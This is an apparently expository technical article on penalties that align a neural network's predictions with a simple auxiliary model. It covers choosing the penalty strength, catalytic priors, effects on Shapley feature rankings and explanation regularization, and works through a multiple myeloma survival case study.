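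This version suits the alignment penalty rather well because the aligned network averages probabilities. At α = 3, a decade of age contributes three quarters of 9.6 percentage points, or 7.2, through g. The rest of the effect of age comes through the true risk and can still vary between patients. However, clipping gives every patient with s above 2.6 a g of exactly 1, although the logistic curve gives only 0.93 at s = 2.6, so the penalty pulls the network towards unintended certainty. Limiting g to a range such as 0.05 to 0.95 prevents this.

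### Which patients to fit it on

Leakage occurs when a model receives information about an outcome in a way that won't be possible for new patients. Suppose g predicts each patient's outcome by copying the outcome of the most similar patient in the records, and the search includes the patient's own record. Then g equals y for every training patient, the blended label equals the plain label at every α, and the penalty has no regularizing effect. A regression with three coefficients, fitted to several hundred patients, leaks very little because one patient's outcome barely changes the coefficients. Deep trees and averages over small groups leak more.

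A different data leak biases the choice of α. If the data used to fit g include the validation patients, g looks more accurate on them than it will on new patients, and validation tends to select too strong a penalty.

Rachidi and colleagues set aside 122 patients to estimate g's coefficients, trained the network on 568 others and kept a further 122 for testing. The separation was incomplete because they chose the pair of features on the network's 568 patients, but choosing one pair out of 153 probably leaks little information. Splitting the data also prevents the network from learning from 15% of the outcomes and makes g's coefficients noisy, since they are estimated from only 122 patients.

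Cross-fitting avoids much of that disadvantage. One divides the training patients into five parts and, for each part, computes the penalty with a version of g fitted to the other four. A patient's outcome then doesn't affect the g used for that patient, and the network still trains on everyone. But this produces five slightly different auxiliary models. Two-feature regressions will be nearly the same, and one can afterwards fit a single g to all the training patients for people to read. Trees may differ even at the first split, in which case no single tree would describe what the network was trained to agree with.

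Ideally, g comes from data other than the network's training set. O'Hagan and Ročková (2025), in *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference*, object to fitting a simple model to a dataset and then using it to support a complex model on the same dataset, because this counts the data twice. They propose labelling imaginary cases with a generative AI model trained on other data. A published risk score serves the same purpose and is much simpler. Either source may reflect different patients or older treatments, so its predictions need checking against local outcomes first.

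### How a cruder model can make the network more accurate

An unpenalised network's predictions depend on which patients happened to be in the training data. Suppose its prediction for one patient is p + e, where the error e averages zero over possible training sets and has variance v. The auxiliary model misses the true risk by a fixed amount b, because it ignores most of the features. The aligned network predicts the weighted average of the two, so its error is (e + αb)/(1 + α), and its mean squared error is

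(v + α²b²)/(1 + α)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives αb² = v, so

best α = v/b²

lowest error = v·b²/(v + b²).

The lowest error is always smaller than both v and b². Take v = 0.02 and b² = 0.01, which means the network is typically off by about 0.14 and g by 0.10. The best α is 2:

| α | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (network alone) | 0.0200 |
| 0.5 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 0.0067 |
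| 4 | 0.0072 |
| 8 | 0.0081 |
| g alone | 0.0100 |

The penalty divides the network's random error by 1 + α and adds a share of g's fixed error that grows with α. Here, any α above 0.5 gives a lower error than either g or the unpenalized network, and error rises so slowly beyond the best α that close agreement with g sacrifices little accuracy. Both results depend on g being more accurate than the unpenalized network. When g is less accurate, the penalty increases the network's error once α exceeds 2v/(b² − v).

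More data change the picture because they reduce v but not b². No number of patients will teach a two-feature formula about a third feature. If v falls in proportion to the number of patients, the same example develops like this:

| Patients | Network alone | Best α | Error at best α | Error at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0200 | 2 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 |
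| 2,000 | 0.0050 | 0.5 | 0.0033 | 0.0050 |
| 8,000 | 0.0013 | 0.125 | 0.0011 | 0.0046 |

With 8,000 patients, a hospital that kept α at 2 would get more than three times the error of an ordinary network. This may be why Kodialam and colleagues, who had the records of 121,593 patients, always found that a strength of zero worked best. In the much smaller myeloma dataset, the two-feature regression was about as accurate on new patients as the unpenalised network, so the penalty had far more room to improve accuracy.

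The calculation assumes that the network reaches the exact weighted average, that its errors average zero, and that g has no random error. A g fitted to 122 patients has some random error, which adds to b² and lowers the best α. The calculation also assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated, but models that learn from the same patients tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors have a covariance of 0.005, the best α in the first example rises to 3, and the error at the best α rises from 0.0067 to 0.0088.

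The same α also applies to every patient, although b² differs between them. The best common value is the mean of v divided by the mean of b², but it can make predictions less accurate for the patients whose g is furthest from their true risk. For the patient with a true risk of 0.8 and a g of 0.4, b² is 0.16. If v is again 0.02, setting α to 2 raises that patient's expected squared error from 0.020 to 0.073.

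A lower squared error doesn't guarantee better accuracy either. For example, if p = 0.55, g = 0.45 and v is again 0.02, setting α = 2 cuts the squared error by two thirds but moves the average prediction to 0.48, on the wrong side of the cut-off. If the errors are normally distributed, the network predicts the more likely outcome for this patient 64% of the time without the penalty and 36% of the time with it.

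### Catalytic priors

Statisticians have studied the same trade-off for models simpler than neural networks. In Bayesian statistics, a prior distribution describes which coefficient values seem plausible before the data come in. *Catalytic prior distributions with application to generalized linear models* (Huang, Stein and colleagues, 2020) builds a prior from imaginary data.

The idea goes back to the US census. Statisticians needed logistic regressions to translate the occupation codes of 1970 into those of 1980, but for some codes they had fewer than ten people. In samples that small, some combination of features often separates the two outcomes perfectly, and the coefficients then grow without limit. The statisticians kept every coefficient finite by adding imaginary people spread over all 2,304 combinations of age, sex, race and other factors, with outcomes in the same proportions as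 in the real sample.

The general method first fits a simple model to the data. It then creates n imaginary patients by drawing each feature separately from the observed values, and gives each patient the outcome that the simple model predicts, which may be fractional. Finally, it fits the complex model to the real and imaginary patients together, with a weight of τ/n on each imaginary one. Together, the imaginary patients therefore count as much as τ real ones. The value of n hardly matters once it is large. *Catalytic Priors* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) recommends at least 400, or four times the number of coefficients if that is more.

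Li and Huang write the resulting objective, for large n, as the total loss on the real patients plus τ times the mean divergence D(g‖h) over imaginary ones. Dividing by the number of real patients, m, gives the alignment objective with α = τ/m. If τ is constant, α shrinks as data accumulate, which matches the formula v/b² when v is inversely proportional to m. By the same conversion, the penalty in the myeloma study, α = 8 with 568 training patients, is as strong as adding 4,544 imaginary patients.

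The simple model can be almost any model the data can support. Huang, Stein and their co-authors mention the overall rate with no features, a regression without interactions, and a regression on a few features that earlier studies found important. If even the regression is unstable, they suggest averaging its predictions with the overall rate. They advise keeping the simple model as simple as possible when the sample is small.

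For τ, the 2022 paper suggests the number of coefficients in the complex model as a default. This would give α = 2.9 for a network with 1,665 parameters and 568 patients, but the rule wasn't designed for networks, whose training often constrains them far more than the parameter count suggests. The 2020 paper offers two more careful methods. One estimates the prediction error at each τ by simulating new outcomes from a preliminary fit, refitting the model to them, and measuring how closely the predictions follow the simulated noise. It then adds a correction for this to the training error. The other method treats τ as another unknown with its own prior.

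Huang and colleagues tested both in simulations with 30 cases and 17 coefficients. They varied how many features mattered and how predictable the outcome was, for nine settings in all, and ran 1,600 simulations of each. Their simple model was just the overall rate. The comparison included ordinary maximum likelihood, which has no prior, and a widely used Cauchy prior that pulls coefficients towards zero. The score is the mean divergence D(p‖h) on new cases, so lower is better. These are the results when half the features mattered:

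| Error rate of a perfect model | Catalytic, τ from estimated error | Catalytic, τ with a prior | Cauchy prior | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.661 | 1.742 | 1.749 | 2.048 |
| 0.2 | 0.648 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 1.107 |
| 0.3 | 0.287 | 0.392 | 0.438 | 0.748 |

The catalytic prior with τ chosen by estimated error came first in all nine settings, and maximum likelihood came last. The ranking is more trustworthy than the values. Under the paper's definition of the score, predicting 0.5 for everyone gives a loss of at most 0.693, and every method in the top row did worse than that, unless the table uses a different scale. The simple model here contained no information about any feature, so the whole gain came from stabilising the fit.

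In one real dataset, the benefit of the catalytic prior disappeared as the sample grew. Huang and colleagues used records of 3,211 people from a job programme in San Diego to estimate the programme's average effect on employment. They compared estimates from random subsamples with the estimate from all 3,211, keeping τ at 24 throughout. With 100 people, the mean squared error was 0.141 for the catalytic prior, 0.722 for the Cauchy prior and over 50 with no prior. With 400 people, the errors were 0.021, 0.025 and 0.027, and with 1,600 all three were 0.003.

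This is good evidence for the general mechanism, but all of these models are regressions with about a dozen coefficients. The available software doesn't cover neural networks either. *catalytic* (Wu, Huang and Li, 2024) provides an R package for generalised linear models and a standard model of survival times.

### Following a user's own signal

The auxiliary predictions can also come from a person. *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, which Alexander Jung co-wrote before the myeloma study, attaches a user signal u to every data point. The signal could be a survey answer, a brain recording made while the user looks at an image, or whether a message contains a word the user considers a warning sign. The penalty is the conditional entropy of the prediction given u, which measures how uncertain someone who knows u would be about the model's output.

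For linear regression the algorithm chooses the weights w and a multiple c together to minimise

Σ (y − w·x)² + λ·Σ (w·x − c·u)².

The second sum is small when the predictions are roughly proportional to the user's signal. It is also small when the predictions hardly vary, since c can then be near zero. A model that predicts the same value for everyone counts as perfectly explainable under this measure, so the measure needs an accompanying accuracy requirement.

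The paper works out the trade-off exactly for a single feature and normally distributed data. The prediction is a slope times x plus a constant, so its standard deviation given u is the size of the slope times the standard deviation of x given u. Capping the entropy is the same as capping this product. If the ordinary least-squares slope satisfies the cap, it is the best choice and the cap doesn't increase the error. Otherwise, the best slope has the same sign as the least-squares slope and the largest size the cap allows, and the mean squared error rises by the variance of x times the square of the reduction in slope.

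Suppose x and y both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The ordinary slope is 0.8, with a mean squared error of 0.36. If x has a standard deviation of 0.5 once u is known, the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.4 for a user who knows u. Capping that at 0.3 lowers the slope to 0.6 and raises the error only to 0.40. A cap of 0.2 raises the error to 0.52, and a cap of 0 raises it to 1. Each further reduction of the same size in the cap adds more error. With one feature, the model can only become more predictable by responding less to that feature. A model with many features could instead shift towards the ones the user has in mind, and the formula doesn't cover that case.

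The paper's weather experiment applies this formula to more than a year of daily records from Nuuksio in Finland, predicting each day's maximum temperature from its minimum. The error necessarily falls as the cap loosens. The user signal was the maximum temperature with noise added, so the experiment involved no human intuition and gives little evidence of how much accuracy would be lost by following one.

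A second experiment classifies tweets as inappropriate or not. Here u indicates whether a tweet contains any of the five most frequent words in inappropriate tweets. The algorithm splits the tweets by u and trains a separate decision tree on each group. Each tree applies at most two further yes-or-no questions to a tweet, on the reasoning that each question adds at most one bit of uncertainty. Accuracy was 0.929 on the tenth of the tweets kept for testing.

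The paper reports nothing to compare that figure with, such as a result for a deeper tree, for a tree of the same depth without the user signal, or for labelling every tweet inappropriate. It also doesn't give the share of tweets that are inappropriate, which would let readers work out the last of these. The signal came from word counts in the labelled data, not from a user. The experiment shows that a very small tree can classify these tweets fairly well, but not how the explainability constraint affected accuracy.

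### Following the death rate among similar patients

A group average can use groups other than official stages. In CURA, Wang and colleagues pull each patient's prediction towards the outcome rate among patients with similar medical notes. They first train a clinical language model, such as BioGPT, to predict an outcome from hospital discharge notes. The model turns each note into a list of numbers, and patients whose lists are close together count as similar. When the outcome is death within seven days of discharge, g is the share of the 200 nearest training patients who died in that time.

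They leave each patient out of the patient's own group, which matters when outcomes are rare. Only 0.88% of patients died within seven days, so including a patient who died in their own group of 200 would add 0.005 to g, more than half the average risk. Some leakage may remain, because the language model used to measure similarity between patients had already been trained on their outcomes.

Wang and colleagues train 32 small networks on top of the fixed language model and average their predictions. The training loss adds two terms to the usual loss on the outcomes. The individual term makes the model less certain where it gives the true outcome a low probability, and the cohort term pulls the model towards g, most strongly where g is near 0.5.

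Wang and colleagues trained versions with and without each term. The Brier score in the table is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Loss for seven-day mortality | AUC | Brier score | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 0.852 | 0.032 | 0.120 |
| With cohort term | 0.851 | 0.023 | 0.118 |
| With individual term | 0.892 | 0.019 | 0.077 |
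| With both | 0.892 | 0.015 | 0.075 |

In all five tasks tested, the full method had a better Brier score and logistic loss than the version trained only on outcomes, with a slightly higher AUC. Most of the improvement came from the individual term. The cohort term, the one that resembles an alignment penalty, barely changed AUC and made the predicted probabilities somewhat more accurate.

Even that improvement is hard to attribute to g. The cohort term's strength is at most 0.01, and it is about 0.0007 for a patient with an average seven-day risk. By the weighted-average formula, a term that weak should hardly change a prediction. The Brier score stayed between 0.013 and 0.016 when the strength was raised a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.5, although the score's standard deviation across repeated splits of the data was 0.003.

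The probabilities also remain poor in absolute terms. Predicting 0.0088 for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.009 and a logistic loss of 0.050, both better than the full method's. In the other four tasks, a constant prediction would also give a better Brier score. The class weight that Wang and colleagues put on the rare outcome probably causes this by inflating the predicted risks. Subtracting the logarithm of that weight from the log-odds after training might well improve the probabilities more than the cohort term does.

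This g is only partly interpretable. Any doctor can use the statement "Nine of the 200 most similar patients died," but a language model determines which patients count as similar.

### Choosing α on validation data

The true risk is unknown, so nobody can compute v/b² directly. One can get a rough starting value, though. Train ten unpenalised networks on random resamples of the training patients and measure how much their predictions for the same patient vary, which estimates v. If the errors of the two models are unrelated, the mean squared gap between the network and g is about v + b². With a gap of 0.03 and a v of 0.02, b² is about 0.01 and the starting value is 2. The rest is a matter of trying strengths around it:

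1. Put the test patients aside before doing anything else, including choosing the features of g.
2. Divide the remaining patients into five parts. Hold out each part in turn, and use only the other four to select g's features, fit its coefficients and fill in missing values.
3. Train networks at α = 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, with several random starting points each. Retune the learning rate and any penalty on the weights at each strength.
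4. Score each network on the held-out part by its ordinary logistic loss on the real outcomes, leaving out the alignment penalty. Record the AUC, the mean disagreement with g and the largest disagreement too.
5. Score g alone in the same way. Also train a set of networks with the overall death rate in place of g. If they gain as much accuracy, then the gain came from regularization in general.

For invented data with v = 0.02 and b² = 0.01, the results might look like this:

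| α | Validation loss | Mean disagreement D(g‖h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.624 | 0.066 |
| 0.5 | 0.602 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.597 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.596 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 0.598 | 0.001 |
| g alone | 0.602 | 0 |

The best choice for accuracy alone is α = 2. Someone who wants the network to stay close to g should decide beforehand how much extra loss is acceptable, then take the largest α within that limit, which is α = 8 for a tolerance of 0.005.

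Differences this small could easily be noise. Comparing two networks patient by patient removes much of it, but if the difference in loss has a standard deviation of 0.2 across patients, its mean over 568 patients still has a standard error of about 0.008. A dataset of this size is enough to show that α = 2 beats α = 0, but not to distinguish among strengths from 1 to 8, so the user has to choose among those based on how much disagreement they will accept.

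A common shortcut is to take the strongest penalty whose loss is within one standard error of the lowest loss. But a smaller and noisier dataset has a larger standard error, so this rule permits a stronger penalty whether or not the penalty does harm. A fixed tolerance for the extra loss avoids this problem, provided the whole margin of error around the extra loss lies within that tolerance.

After choosing α, one trains the final network on all five parts and evaluates it once on the test patients. This network trains on a quarter more patients than the networks in the comparison, so keeping τ = αm constant means multiplying α by 0.8. The same rule gives a first guess for α when new records arrive, so if the number of patients doubles, one halves α and runs the comparison again.

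## What happens to the ranking of features

Aligning a network with a model of age and LDH usually moves those two features up the SHAP ranking. One can calculate how far they move at each penalty strength with simple arithmetic, and so largely predict the new ranking before training the aligned network.

### Shapley values average as predictions do

For any model f, let v_f(S) be the average prediction when the features in the set S are fixed at this patient's values and the others vary as they do in the dataset. Let φ(f) be a feature's Shapley value in f.

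The idealised aligned network predicts h = (p + αg)/(1 + α). The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so

v_h(S) = (v_p(S) + α·v_g(S))/(1 + α).

Each step in the Shapley calculation is a difference between two such values, and the Shapley value is the average of the steps. Taking differences and averages leaves the weights as they were, so on the probability scale

φ(h) = (φ(p) + α·φ(g))/(1 + α).

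For the 80-year-old with an LDH level of 250, the Shapley values in g were 0.121 for age and 0.097 for LDH. Suppose that the values in the unpenalised network, which estimates p, are 0.05 for age, 0.03 for LDH and 0.15 for free light chains (antibody fragments that myeloma cells release into the blood). At α = 3, the values are (0.05 + 3 × 0.121)/4 = 0.103 for age, 0.080 for LDH and 0.15/4 = 0.038 for light chains.

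The model g does not use light chains, so φ(g) is zero for them and their value shrinks to 1/(1 + α) of its original size. The same happens to every other feature that g does not use. Because the factor is the same for all these features and for all patients, their order relative to one another stays the same at every penalty strength.

The formula also lets someone with an unpenalised network and g predict the ranking at any α by computing Shapley values once for each model and combining them. If a trained aligned network has a clearly different ranking, training did something other than average the two models.

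The derivation relies on additivity, which holds for any model. But *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds that Shapley values are of limited use for models that are not themselves sums of separate feature effects. Averaging these values correctly doesn't make them easier to interpret.

### A small penalty can reorder the features

If a feature pushes each patient's prediction in the same direction in both models, the mean absolute Shapley values used to rank the features are averaged in the same way as the signed values. For example, the mean absolute values might be 0.10 for light chains, 0.09 for age and 0.08 for LDH in the unpenalised network, and 0, 0.12 and 0.10 respectively in g.

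Age ranks above light chains when 0.09 + 0.12α exceeds 0.10, which happens when α is above 0.01/0.12, or about 0.08. LDH ranks above them when 0.08 + 0.10α exceeds 0.10, which happens when α is above 0.2.

| α | Light chains | Age | LDH | Share of the gap to g closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.095 | 0.083 | 17% |
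| 1 | 0.050 | 0.105 | 0.090 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 89% |

When the penalty is just strong enough that LDH ranks level with light chains, the network's predictions have moved only a sixth of the way towards g. Any stronger penalty gives the same order, so you can't tell from the ranking whether the network has barely changed or nearly copies g.

Features can also top the ranking without dominating the predictions. The myeloma data have eighteen features. If each of the remaining fifteen has a mean absolute value of 0.04 in the unpenalised network, age and LDH account for 20% of the total attribution at α = 0, 36% at α = 1 and 73% at α = 8. At α = 1 they rank first and second, but nearly two thirds of the attribution comes from features that g doesn't contain. Reporting these shares would be more informative than reporting the order, and would take no extra computation.

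### Opposite signs and log-odds

When a feature has opposite effects in the two models, the effects partly cancel. A g that reflects medical opinion might raise a pneumonia patient's predicted risk by 0.12 for having asthma, while a network trained on hospital records lowers it by 0.06. At α = 0.5, the aligned network gives asthma a value of zero for this patient. At α = 1 the value is 0.03, and at α = 8 it is 0.10. If many patients are like this one, asthma first falls in the ranking and then rises as α grows, even though the penalty favours a model that uses it. For features in g, the averaged absolute values in the table above are therefore upper limits, which the network reaches only when the signs agree.

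The derivation also depends on measuring effects in probabilities. Many analysts compute Shapley values on log-odds, but the log-odds of an average do not equal the average of the log-odds. Suppose a high light-chain level raises one patient's p from 0.50 to 0.80, and a high calcium level raises another's from 0.95 to 0.99. Let g be 0.4 for both patients and α be 3.

| Size of the change | Light chains | Calcium |
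|---|---|---|
| In p, as a probability | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| In h, as a probability | 0.075 | 0.01 |
| In p, as log-odds | 1.39 | 1.65 |
| In h, as log-odds | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Both changes shrink to a quarter when measured as probabilities. When measured as log-odds, the effect of light chains shrinks to about a fifth and that of calcium to a fortieth. This is because small changes in probability are large changes in log-odds near the extremes, and averaging with g moves the second patient's predicted probability far from the extreme. Calcium has the larger effect before alignment and the smaller one afterwards, so features that g ignores can change places in a ranking by log-odds.

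### Correlated features and two kinds of Shapley value

Hiding a feature requires deciding what values it could take. The interventional version draws these values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known features, while the conditional version draws them only from patients who resemble this one on those features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two versions agree in general only when the features are independent.

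Interventional and conditional Shapley values can differ on whether a feature matters at all. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data on 25,535 Americans, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero, because the model never receives it, but a nonzero conditional value, because it carries information about the features the model does use.

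For an aligned network, φ(g) for light chains is therefore zero only in the interventional version. If g is linear in LDH, for example, light chains and LDH might follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. When LDH comes first in the order, revealing the light chains adds nothing to the prediction of g. When light chains come first, each standard deviation they lie from average shifts the expected LDH level by half a standard deviation. Averaging the two cases gives light chains a quarter of the credit that LDH would get in the interventional version for an equally unusual level. If LDH would get 0.10, light chains get 0.025. As α grows, the value for light chains approaches 0.025 instead of zero, and features with different correlations shrink by different proportions.

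The weighted average still holds in both versions, despite an apparent counterexample for conditional values in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019). The example uses the functions y² and x at the point where x and y are both 5. When each function is explained using both variables, y has a value of 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to its value of 13.25 for the sum of the functions. Sundararajan and Najmi instead compare 13.25 with 22.5 + 0, but those figures come from explaining each function using only its own variable.

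Correlation causes a more serious problem for interventional values. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two measurements, x₁ and x₂, that are almost identical in every case, and a third, x₃, that is independent of them. The models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and 2x₁ + x₃ make almost the same predictions on real data. x₁ and x₂ get about equal interventional credit in the first model, but in the second x₁ gets twice as much and x₂ gets none. The conditional values are nearly the same for both models.

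They also prove that conditional Shapley values can't differ by more than the predictions do. If the predictions of h and g differ by 0.01 in root mean square over the patients, their conditional values, with all features taken together, differ by at most 0.01. The conditional ranking of a closely aligned network must therefore resemble g's, except where features are nearly tied, and computing it adds little to what the predictions already show.

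Interventional values do add something, because they depend on how the network treats combinations of features that no real patient has. The true risk p has no meaning for such combinations, so the network's predictions there depend partly on chance in training, and the formula for φ(h) may fail. Using shuffled patients as penalty points constrains these predictions, because it penalizes the network for disagreeing with g on many of the same combinations.

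Chen and colleagues recommend interventional values for explaining a particular model. They tested this on a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults, setting each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. Interventional values seem right for aligned networks too, since the question is what the network does with its inputs. Rachidi and colleagues don't specify which version they used for the myeloma network, or whether they measured probabilities or log-odds.

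### What a changed ranking shows

Rachidi and colleagues found that age and LDH were the top two features at every penalty strength from 1 to 8, and treat this as a sign of interpretability. But the penalty pulls predictions towards a model based on age and LDH, so it raises the importance of both almost by construction. Their rise confirms that the optimiser reduced the penalty, but isn't independent evidence that the network's predictions about myeloma have a sound basis.

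For example, suppose someone builds g from an irrelevant feature, shoe size, and sets the coefficient by hand so that the mean absolute Shapley value is 0.12. (A fitted coefficient would be close to zero.) If shoe size has a value of only 0.005 in the unpenalised network, it has about 0.06 in the aligned network at α = 1. That puts it at the top of the ranking, above light chains at 0.05. By this measure the method would have worked just as well, even though the network would be worse.

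An unchanged ranking would be more surprising than a changed one, and so more informative. It could mean that the penalty was too weak, that the code contained an error, or that the two models disagreed about the direction of an effect.

Defenders can reply that the method's whole purpose is to steer the network towards trusted features. Doctors already have good reasons to believe that age and LDH matter in myeloma. If they want a network that relies mainly on those two, checking whether it does is no more circular than checking any other product against its specification.

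This reply is correct, but it supports a narrower claim than "interpretable". It needs evidence about reliance, such as the share of attribution, because the order alone can change at α = 0.08. It also means the ranking is only as good as the reasons for trusting g, which have to come from outside the experiment. Some of those reasons exist for age and LDH, since both were known risk factors. But the ranking ignores signs, so it can't show whether the network uses age and LDH in the right direction.

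### Whether attributions follow predictions in image networks

The averaging formula describes an ideal network and one kind of attribution. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, studied ordinary distillation between real networks. Their teacher was ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers, and their student was ResNet-34, which has 34. They trained the student with five settings of w and T, where w is the weight on the teacher's soft labels, 1 − w is the weight on the true labels, and T is the temperature, which softens both models' probabilities. At T = 1, a weight of w corresponds to a penalty strength of α = w/(1 − w), so w = 0.5 gives α = 1.

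They then drew heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction and measured how much of the heat fell on the object in the photograph. A method called Grad-CAM produced the coarse heatmaps, and a pixel-level variant produced the fine ones.

| Student | Accuracy | Coarse heat on object | Fine heat on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without distillation | 73.3% | 9.2% | 20.3% |
| T = 1, w = 0.5 | 74.0% | 9.7% | 18.5% |
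| T = 4, w = 0.5 | 73.3% | 8.2% | 18.1% |
| T = 10, w = 0.5 | 73.4% | 8.4% | 18.5% |
| T = 4, w = 0.1 | 74.0% | 9.5% | 18.6% |
| T = 4, w = 0.9 | 71.6% | 7.7% | 16.1% |

The fine score fell in all five settings, and it fell most when the teacher had the heaviest weight. The teacher's fine score was 33.9%, so distillation moved the student further from the teacher on this measure. Czufarow and Babin conclude that the weight w matters far more than the temperature T. Their coarse scores don't really support this, because raising T from 1 to 4 lowered the score by 1.5 percentage points, while raising w from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered it by only 0.6.

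The coarse results are also shaky because the undistilled ResNet-34 scores 6.3% in a second comparison in the same study, instead of 9.2%. One distilled student scores 8.3%, so whether it looks better or worse than the undistilled network depends on which figure is used. More fundamentally, the study compares heatmaps with outlines of the objects, not with the teacher's heatmaps. If the teacher's heatmaps highlight the background, a student could score badly for reproducing them.

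Studies that compare student and teacher directly find more evidence of transfer. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) reports that distilled students closely mimic how their teachers learn features. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, cite an earlier finding that a distilled student's Grad-CAM heatmaps resemble the teacher's more than an independently trained network's do. They tried to strengthen this resemblance by adding a loss term that grows as the two models' heatmaps diverge.

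With 50 training images per class, the extra term raised the student's accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9% and its agreement with the teacher from 55.5% to 61.7% of images. With the full dataset of over a million images, accuracy stayed at 71.8% and agreement rose only from 81.2% to 81.6%. When data are scarce, matching the teacher's predictions only partly determines how the student reaches them, and matching its explanations as well determines more of it. This probably also applies to a hospital with 568 training patients.

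### Penalties on the attributions themselves

A network can also learn from a penalty on its attributions without copying any model's predictions. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, penalises input gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. A person marks the inputs that should not matter. For two outcomes, the penalty for each marked input x is

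λ·( ∂/∂x [ln h + ln(1 − h)] )².

In the myeloma case, one could mark the sixteen features other than age and LDH. The network would then have to ignore those features as far as possible, but it could learn any relationship between age, LDH and survival. The alignment penalty instead pulls the effects of age and LDH towards the curve in g, and leaves the other features with 1/(1 + α) of their influence.

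Ross tested the gradient penalty on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test, because it had learned to rely on the square. After Ross marked the square as irrelevant, the network's test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as a network trained and tested on digits without squares.

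This is much better evidence than a changed ranking. Accuracy on images where the shortcut fails is a separate measurement that could have been low, whereas small gradients at the square would only confirm that the penalty worked. But the experiment requires someone to know about the shortcut beforehand. Ross also warns that validation data with the same shortcut is unreliable for choosing λ, and suggests raising λ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are of similar size.

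With two outcomes, the derivative equals (1 − 2h) times the slope of the log-odds, so the penalty vanishes at the usual cut-off, h = 0.5, however strongly the network responds to the forbidden feature. Penalising the slope of the log-odds itself would avoid this, but Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez report in *The Neural LASSO* that it worked less well in their experiments.

Their version needs no marks and penalises the absolute gradients of all inputs, so that each prediction depends on only a few of them. On a task of predicting deaths from sepsis with 47 features, the penalty raised a network's AUC from 0.708 to 0.827 and cut the average number of features with a sizeable gradient from 35 to 20. Most of the gain probably came from regularization in general, since an ordinary penalty on the weights gave 0.816 with 27 features, and logistic regression gave 0.809 with 29. The gradient penalty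 reduced the AUC from 0.900 to 0.820 on a task of sorting newsgroup posts, which draws on thousands of words.

One can penalise Shapley values as well. Saadallah (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, trained an ensemble of decision trees with a penalty for spreading attribution over many features. Across five classification datasets, the average AUC rose from 0.959 to 0.964, and a score for how much attribution the top features received rose from 0.855 to 0.891. The second result has the same weakness as the myeloma ranking, because the penalty directly rewards concentrating attribution on a few features.

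Even an improvement that the penalty doesn't directly reward may be weak evidence of what a network relies on. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain tumour classifier on 3,064 scans, with a penalty that made its Grad-CAM heatmaps consistent when they flipped or cropped a scan. The share of heat inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%, although the penalty used no information about tumour location.

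They then changed the scans and watched the predictions. Restoring the hottest pixels to a blank image recovered the prediction somewhat better than before, and the score rose from 0.73 to 0.78. Deleting the hottest pixels damaged the prediction less than before. That score rose from 0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better. A third test, which removed whole regions, gave 0.57 for both networks. The heatmaps had moved towards the tumours, but the tests did not consistently show that they had become a better guide to what the network used.

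## A worked case: five-year survival in multiple myeloma

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, the blood cells that make antibodies. In March 2026, Rachidi, Bozorgpanah, Fey and Jung published a study of 812 patients at Helsinki University Hospital that aimed to predict which of them would die within five years. 417 of them did. The features were age and blood measurements, including LDH, albumin, haemoglobin, beta-2 microglobulin (a protein that builds up as the tumour grows and the kidneys weaken) and the two types of free light chain, kappa and lambda.

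Rachidi's master's thesis, *Explainable machine learning in cancer survival prediction* (2025), includes a trial run of the method, also on Helsinki records. The auxiliary model g used age, haemoglobin and platelets, three features that earlier models in the thesis had relied on. At α = 1, the aligned network classified 70.5% of the test patients correctly and agreed with g's yes-or-no prediction for 90.2% of them. CatBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scored 68.1% and 70.8% on two versions of the data without alignment.

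For the 2026 study, the auxiliary model was a logistic regression on age and LDH. These two features came from the search over all pairs, although the abstract describes them as manually chosen. Age was the only feature kept from the thesis model. The two searches had different candidate features because the thesis used measurements from many different days, but a doctor shown both formulas might reasonably ask why platelets appear only in the earlier one.

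Rachidi and colleagues trained networks without a penalty and at strengths from 1 to 8, and tested everything on the same 122 patients.

### Four patients out of 122

| Model | Test accuracy | Correct predictions out of 122 |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary model g | 0.697 | 85 |
| Network, α = 0 | 0.689 | 84 |
| Best aligned network | 0.721 | 88 |

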